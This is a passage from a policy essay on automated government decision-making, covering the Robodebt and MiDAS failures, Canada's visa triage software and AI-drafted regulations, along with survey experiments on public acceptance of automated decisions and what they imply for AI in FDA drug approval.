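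Officials had previously used such mismatches mainly as a reason to investigate, and investigated about 20,000 cases a year. At its peak, the automated scheme started about 20,000 cases in a week. It saved labour by making recipients disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Later versions brought staff back into more cases, but the averaging continued.

The department acknowledged early on that about a fifth of the people who got a first letter owed nothing. This figure understates the problem. Averaging could not legally prove a debt, so every debt that relied on it was invalid, even if the person had been overpaid. In 2021 the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy estimated that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

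The government had known about the legal flaw since 2014, when a department received legal advice that the plan would need a change in the law. From March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. An appeal would have produced a public ruling, but the department did not appeal and kept averaging other people's incomes. It did not concede until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized.

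The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debts. Its July 2023 report criticised former ministers and senior officials by name and, in a sealed chapter, referred some people for possible legal action. A public service inquiry later found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. The government repaid the money it had collected and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, then another A$475 million in 2025.

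### MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. In October 2013 its unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared the earnings claimants reported with those their employers reported. If an employer had reported only a quarterly total, the software could spread it evenly over every week of the quarter, including weeks when the person had no job.

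When the figures did not match, the system sent the claimant questions asking whether they had misled the agency on purpose. If the claimant ticked certain answers or did not reply within ten days, the system recorded fraud. Many people never saw the questions, because the system sent them to online accounts that claimants stopped checking once their benefits ended. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, so someone accused of receiving $1,000 too much could owe $5,000 plus interest. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds.

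The agency eventually reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, with results that the Detroit Free Press reported in 2017.

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings | Wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

The cases staff handled may have differed from the rest, so the gap between 85 and 44 percent does not measure how much staff helped. But 44 percent is a terrible error rate for fraud accusations, and it supports Green's warning that adding a person does not make a bad system safe.

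Claimants and their lawyers exposed the errors. Legal clinics noticed that judges kept overturning the findings, a group of claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in 2015, and the state's auditor criticised the system in 2016. By then the agency had stopped making fully automated findings. It refunded about $21 million. The governor's administration moved the agency's director to a different job in 2017. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court let claimants seek damages from the state, which settled for another $20 million.

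Robodebt and MiDAS did this damage without modern AI. Averaging is simple division, and any clerk could apply the rule that silence means guilt. A clerk working through cases one at a time might have become suspicious when so many people turned up with payslips, and could not have harmed so many people so quickly. The rules were also easy to explain once somebody obtained them, so a more transparent algorithm would not have solved the problem, which was that officials had chosen a method that could not establish what the law required them to prove.

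Complaints alone often fail to stop such systems. Karanicolas (2024) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* that people in Arkansas and Idaho complained early about automated cuts to their home care, but that it took lawsuits to expose the problems.

### Half of a visa decision

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from overseas by complexity. For some applications, the software also decides that the applicant is eligible, and officials make the rest of the decision. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the government's own assessment of the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

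An application goes through roughly these steps:

1. The software sorts the application into a tier.
2. It finds some applicants eligible. It can't find anyone ineligible, so officers assess the eligibility of everyone else.
3. An officer checks whether the law bars the applicant from Canada for some other reason. This applies even to people the software has found eligible, and the officer can reopen the question of eligibility if something looks wrong.
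4. The officer makes the final decision. Only officers refuse applications.

The government does not tell officers which rules the software used or what it concluded. This is a sensible precaution against automation bias, because officers can't defer to conclusions they haven't seen. They may still infer something from the kinds of file they receive.

The software is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that people can read, and the department updates it every three months. Reviewers at Canada's National Research Council suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain, although it was not explaining the tree to applicants. The government's assessment mentions tests for bias and logs of officers' overrides, but repeatedly notes that such records are not public.

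The government had rated the system's effect on people's rights as "little to no impact". Applicants on Reddit tried to work out the system's criteria from one another's results. One described a friend who was refused a transit visa for a four-hour layover because of his finances, although he had reported having C$1,500 for the stop. Others compared waiting times and worried about missing a job offer or the birth of a grandchild.

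These posts are weak evidence against the software. People who have been refused are more likely to post, only about 5 percent of the posts in the collection dealt specifically with visitor visas, and human officers made every refusal. But Das and colleagues identify an effect that the official assessment largely misses. A system that never refuses anyone can still harm applicants by putting them in a slower queue, and they receive no letter that they could appeal. An FDA system that sorted drug applications into quick and slow reviews could harm patients waiting for a treatment in the same way.

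### AI that marks rules for repeal or drafts new ones

The DOGE proposal that Dooling calls absurd relied on an AI tool to find federal regulations that no law requires. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the tool had already evaluated more than 1,000 sections of the housing department's regulations in under two weeks. Staff then reviewed the results. One employee told the newspaper that the tool had made several errors, including misreading the law behind correctly worded rules.

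After an AI marks a rule for repeal, officials must still propose the change, usually take public comments, and give reasons that a court can examine. These steps are fairly likely to expose a wrong "delete", provided staff have enough time to read the law themselves, but a wrong "keep" may go unnoticed because nobody has to act on it.

The Department of Transportation went further and planned to draft new rules with Google's Gemini. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that an official who demonstrated the idea expected AI to do 80 to 90 percent of the writing while staff checked it. The department's top lawyer told colleagues that rules only had to be "good enough". Gemini's output looked like a proposed rule, but one employee noticed that it lacked the legal text that would go into the regulations. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

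Neither report describes a rule that took effect without human approval. The department's experiment still raises the problem of how carefully people check. An employee easily spots a missing section, but a safety limit with the wrong number looks like any other sentence, and the public may know too little to object.

### Five features compared

These cases can't show how often automated government decisions go wrong. A Royal Commission spent almost a year on Robodebt, but nobody investigates when software correctly lists a vitamin or releases a harmless crate of mangoes. Some failures also go unnoticed, such as a listed medicine that doesn't work. However, the cases can show which conditions limit the harm when a system makes mistakes.

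| Decision | Reversible? | Who bears an error? | Is the rule clear? | Who can appeal? | Later audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian listing | Mostly, by cancellation or recall | Consumers | Yes for ingredients, less so for evidence | The company, if it loses its listing | Reviews of about 1% a year |
| FDA import release | Only until people use the product | Consumers | Yes, but staff can change it | The importer, if the FDA detains the goods | Some surveillance sampling |
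| Robodebt | Money yes, distress no | Benefit recipients | Precise but unlawful | Recipients, but rulings did not stop the scheme | Came too late for most people |
| MiDAS | Money yes, after years | Unemployed people | Precise, but could not show intent | Claimants, if they saw the notice | State auditor, then the agency |
| Canadian eligibility finding | Yes, until the officer decides | The public, if too lenient; applicants, if too slow | Readable, but unpublished | Applicants, through the courts, after a refusal | Regular, but mostly unpublished |
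| AI-drafted rule | Yes, before adoption | Everyone the rule protects or restricts | No | The public, through comments and lawsuits | Depends on the agency |
| Approval of a new drug | Sales yes, injuries no | Patients | Only partly | The company, if refused | Safety monitoring after sale |

Australia's listing system, Canada's visa software and PREDICT all automate decisions in the applicant's favour and leave refusals to people, whereas MiDAS and Robodebt automated accusations. An agency can often safely automate favourable decisions about benefits, since a wrong payment costs the treasury some money. In product regulation, however, a decision in the company's favour moves the risk to its customers. Australia's system is tolerable because officials have already restricted what a listed product may contain, which they can't do for a molecule that nobody has taken before.

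Drug approval shares some of the worst features of the import and listing systems. The people harmed by a wrong approval played no part in it and may never connect their illness with the product. Robodebt's victims at least knew they had received a bill, and many could use payslips to show it was wrong. But a patient who has a heart attack can't tell whether the drug caused it, so regulators have to compare large numbers of patients to find out.

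Medical devices vary more. A hospital can stop using a faulty thermometer the same day, but removing a faulty heart valve means another operation. A regulator could also write down most of what it needs to check in a thermometer, such as accuracy at a list of temperatures. The valve is harder to review because the regulator must judge how much extra risk is acceptable for patients who may die without one.

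An agency can improve later audits more easily than the other features, but the audits have to measure the right thing. Karanicolas describes COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker audited it and found it about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but missed that its errors tended to overstate the danger posed by Black defendants and understate the danger posed by white defendants. An audit of automated device decisions could fail in the same way if it measured only the share of correct decisions, without separating unsafe approvals from wrongful refusals.

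## Surveys of what the public accepts

People who got a Robodebt letter had a strong reason to dislike automated decisions. Most people have no such experience, so researchers use survey experiments to find out what they would accept. They give randomly chosen groups different versions of a short description, such as one in which an official decides and one in which a computer does, and compare the ratings. The ratings measure how legitimate or fair people think the decision is, which may differ from whether the agency has the right to make it.

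### The value of an overseer

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, asked 599 American online workers to rate government decisions. About half rated decisions made by people, and the rest rated decisions made by a computer program. Each participant read 30 randomly varied descriptions of decisions about potholes, school funding, police patrols, parole, or services under the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid. Between 10 and 50 percent of the decisions were wrong. Participants used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate.

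| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Computer, with no oversight and no notice to citizens | −26.4 |
| People | −8.7 |
| Computer, with notice to citizens | −3.9 |
| Computer, with a professional overseeing the decision | +8.9 |

Other things being equal, each 10-percentage-point increase in the error rate lowered a computer's rating by about 11 points. Adding an overseer to a computer that had neither oversight nor notice raised its rating by about 34 points, as much as cutting the error rate by more than 30 percentage points. Compared with notice alone, an overseer improved the rating by as much as cutting the error rate by about 10 percentage points.

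Participants knew the error rate, because each description stated it just before mentioning the overseer. They may have assumed that the overseer would prevent future mistakes, but the sample description does not mention that the overseer could overturn decisions or would check individual cases. In Waldman and Martin's list of wordings, the overseer is a "privacy professional", who would not necessarily know which patients need a wheelchair.

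The overseer mattered more when the stakes were higher, the opposite of what Waldman and Martin had expected. Compared with notice alone, it added 13 points for health services and 19 for parole. For potholes it added only about 2, a difference that could be due to chance.

The low rating for human decisions is partly due to the survey's design. Some descriptions had the decision-maker use data on citizens' web browsing, which lowered the rating by almost 23 points for a human but only 8 for a computer. Participants also penalized human errors more, lowering the rating by about 15 points for every additional 10 percentage points of errors, compared with 11 for a computer.

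### How much the person has to do

*Governing algorithmic decisions* tested only whether an overseer was present or absent. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) varied how much work the person did in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*. They recruited 1,598 Americans online and gave each of them three scenarios: police choosing where to search people for weapons, a school choosing students, and officials choosing where refugees should live. Each participant saw the same level of human involvement in all three and rated the arrangement's fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7.

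| Arrangement | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Computer advises, and the person always does a separate analysis | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Computer usually determines the decision, and the person only sometimes does a separate analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Computer alone, and nobody can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The differences were small. Fairness ratings for the best and worst arrangements were about a third of a standard deviation apart, and even the computer alone scored above the scale's midpoint of 4. Participants rated a person who usually followed the computer about as fair as a person working without one, and the gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

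An agency could therefore keep most of the public's approval while its officials checked very little. The FDA says experts verify every stage of Elsa's work, which is close to the best-rated arrangement. If its reviewers are too busy to do that, the real arrangement is closer to the one in the third row, but the public would be judging the one the FDA described. When participants knew about the difference, they rated the arrangement with a separate analysis in every case 0.36 points higher.

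Participants' beliefs about accuracy explained much of their preference for a person who always does a separate analysis. Those beliefs did not explain their dislike of the computer alone, which they expected to be about as accurate as a person alone but still rated less fair.

In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, a German experiment on a realistic use of AI in planning, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) asked 1,205 people about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version an AI system proposed the sites, and in the other a citizens' council did. A public authority made the final decision in both. Participants rated the AI version 0.23 points lower on a five-point scale for letting people like them take part. The two versions did not differ detectably in how fair the process seemed, how well it would achieve its goals, or how acceptable the decision was. Telling participants that energy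 was a matter of national security did not change these results.

The lower score for participation may have little to do with AI, because a citizens' council lets citizens take part. Ordinary planning by officials might have scored no better than the AI. Lünich and colleagues also did not test decisions made by AI alone, though they cite several earlier experiments in which people preferred joint decisions to these.

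None of these three experiments varied the right to appeal or the explanation people received, so they can't show whether Abiri's proposals for letters of reasons and a second review would make automated decisions more acceptable.

### Which decisions people would give to a machine

Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024) surveyed people in the UK in three studies and found that they wanted AI to support public decisions rather than make them alone. According to the abstract of *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, participants thought AI added less legitimacy than human decision-makers did. They thought AI, like human experts, added legitimacy mainly through better results, and less through citizens' participation or a fair process. They also thought AI was more suitable for decisions with little ideological content.

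That last finding suggests that the public would probably be less willing to let a machine check a generic version of the abortion pill mifepristone than a generic blood-pressure drug, even though the two checks involve much the same chemistry.

Studies disagree about how people judge automated decisions when the stakes are high. *In AI we trust?* (Araujo, Helberger and colleagues, 2020) found general concern about automated decisions in a national sample of 958 people. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's summary, however, participants judged these decisions fairer than human ones when the consequences were severe. This is hard to reconcile with the lower ratings Waldman and Martin found for computers deciding on parole and health care. Complexity may matter as much as stakes. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also cite a 2021 study by Nagtegaal, in which public employees thought algorithms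 fairer for simple tasks and people fairer for complex ones.

Attitudes also depend on what people think of the officials. In a 2021 experiment by Miller and Keiser, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to police officers after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force had too few Black officers. People who expect officials to treat them badly may find a machine more attractive.

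In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 33 percent of 1,012 participants would rather have an AI make a community decision quickly by applying existing rules than hold a longer meeting in person. When the organisation asked how communities should decide, almost half chose to have people make the decision themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues.

### Nearby questions about drugs

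No published poll seems to cover whether AI should approve drugs or medical devices without a person making the decision. The closest evidence comes from polls on drug standards, AI in medical care, and trust in the FDA.

Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter, reports a Politico poll of 3,851 people in March 2026, in which respondents favoured rigorous standards for new drugs over earlier access with less complete safety testing. This suggests that speed alone would not persuade most people to accept automated approval. Respondents were choosing how much testing to require, not who should review the results, so the poll does not show that they would object to a machine that was both quicker and stricter.

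Americans have become less willing to have AI involved in their own care. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports polling for Ohio State University's medical center, in which 42 percent were open to it in 2026, down from 52 percent in 2024. The share who thought AI could make health care more efficient fell from 64 to 55 percent. People might be even more cautious about AI in drug approvals, because a patient can ask a doctor not to use AI but can't ask the FDA to review a drug without it. Or they might care less, because they never see the review.

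Trust in the FDA has fallen too. In February surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 74 to 76 percent of Americans trusted the FDA and two other federal health agencies in 2024, but 60 to 62 percent did in 2026. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the range was 59 to 61 percent by August, compared with 87 percent for people's own doctor or other primary care provider.

Survey results depend heavily on the exact question. Another 2026 poll, reported by Scientific American, found that 53 percent trusted the FDA to improve health. In a poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, fewer than half were confident that the agency could act independently.

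Low trust could raise or lower support for automation. People who think politicians interfere with the FDA's scientists might welcome a machine that applies the same standard to every company. But the agency's leaders would choose the machine and could change its settings. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, the public has more confidence in the health agencies' career scientists than in their political leaders, so replacing the scientists could remove the part of the agency that people trust most.

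The most reasonable inference is that Americans would accept AI that helps FDA reviewers more readily than AI that approves drugs on its own, and that the gap would be larger for decisions on new drugs than for checks that a file is complete. Nobody can estimate the size of the gap from ratings of parole decisions and school admissions.

### Twenty seconds per decision

Participants in Waldman and Martin's experiment took about ten minutes to rate 30 decisions, or roughly 20 seconds each. They had no stake in the outcomes, unlike the visa applicants whose posts Das and colleagues studied.

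The two American samples were also unrepresentative. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's sample was 63 percent men, and about half the participants were under 35, while the people most affected by drug approvals are often older. Lünich and colleagues matched their sample to the German population by age, gender and education.

The error rates and the type of error make the results harder to apply to drug review. Every decision-maker Waldman and Martin described was wrong at least 10 percent of the time, and every mistake in their health scenario denied care to a patient who needed it. A drug reviewer can also err by approving a dangerous drug. Where that is possible, people might want an overseer more, or they might want the most accurate reviewer available, human or not.

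Opinions may also have changed since the experiments. Lünich and colleagues published in 2026, but their participants answered in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They had to imagine being advised by an AI, which many people have since experienced. Ravi Tripathi, who oversees medical computing at Ohio State's medical center, thinks the fall in support for AI in health care is part of the usual hype cycle for a new technology. If he is right, support could recover, and a poll taken this year would be a poor basis for a permanent rule.

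Acceptance can also depend on whether people like the result, though legal researchers disagree about this, as Waldman and Martin explain. Some have found that people accept even a ruling against them if the process was fair, while others have found that people who dislike a ruling think less of the court. The German wind-power data fit the second view better. Participants who were one point more favourable to wind power on a five-point scale rated the process about half a point higher for fairness and suitability, whereas using AI made no detectable difference. This is only a correlation, but a patient who gets a long-awaited drug may similarly consider a machine's approval of it fair, while the family of someone injured by the drug may not.

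The public's reaction to the first serious injury from a machine-approved drug is hard to predict. Waldman and Martin found that computers lose less legitimacy after a mistake than people do. Lünich and colleagues cite contrary research on "algorithm aversion," in which people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after it makes a bad choice.

### Public acceptance and good reasons

Suppose an agency adds a supervisor like the one in the earlier invented example, who raises errors from 20 to 43 per 1,000 files. If Waldman and Martin's estimates held at such low error rates, the extra errors would lower the system's perceived legitimacy by about 2.5 points, while the supervisor's presence would raise it by about 11 points compared with notice alone. The public would then see the system as more legitimate even though it made more than twice as many errors.

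Whether the public's preference for a human supervisor is a good reason to keep one depends on why people hold it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results suggest that people like a closely involved official largely because they expect fewer errors. That belief can be tested, and Green and others have given reasons to doubt it. If tests show that the official doesn't reduce errors, the agency should say so instead of relying on the public's mistaken belief.

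People's dislike of a machine deciding alone is harder to dismiss, because it remained when Hermstrüwer and Langenbach accounted for expected accuracy. People may sensibly want a human who can give reasons for the decision and answer for it, though that supports having someone take a real part in the decision more than having someone quickly sign it off.

A majority can also accept an improper practice or reject a sound one. If 80 percent of Americans were happy for software to approve drugs, the FDA would still need legal authority to allow it, and patients would still need protection from its errors. Lünich and Kieslich compared human and algorithmic decisions about COVID-19 and concluded that people may not regard an automated system as legitimate even if it is trustworthy.

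Regulators still have a practical reason to care about acceptance, because a safe drug can't help patients who refuse to take it. The Annenberg center found that Americans were almost four times as likely to say they would accept advice on vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B from the American Academy of Pediatrics as from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If patients distrusted machine approvals to a similar degree, some would avoid good drugs, and the harm could outweigh the benefit of faster review.

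A better survey would give participants the facts they need to judge a human supervisor. Researchers could describe a specific review step, such as checking a generic drug's chemistry, and state how many unsafe approvals and wrongful refusals occur with and without the supervisor. They could then vary whether the supervisor reads the file, gives reasons or only signs the decision. If people still wanted a supervisor who made the results worse, researchers could ask what purpose they thought the supervisor served.
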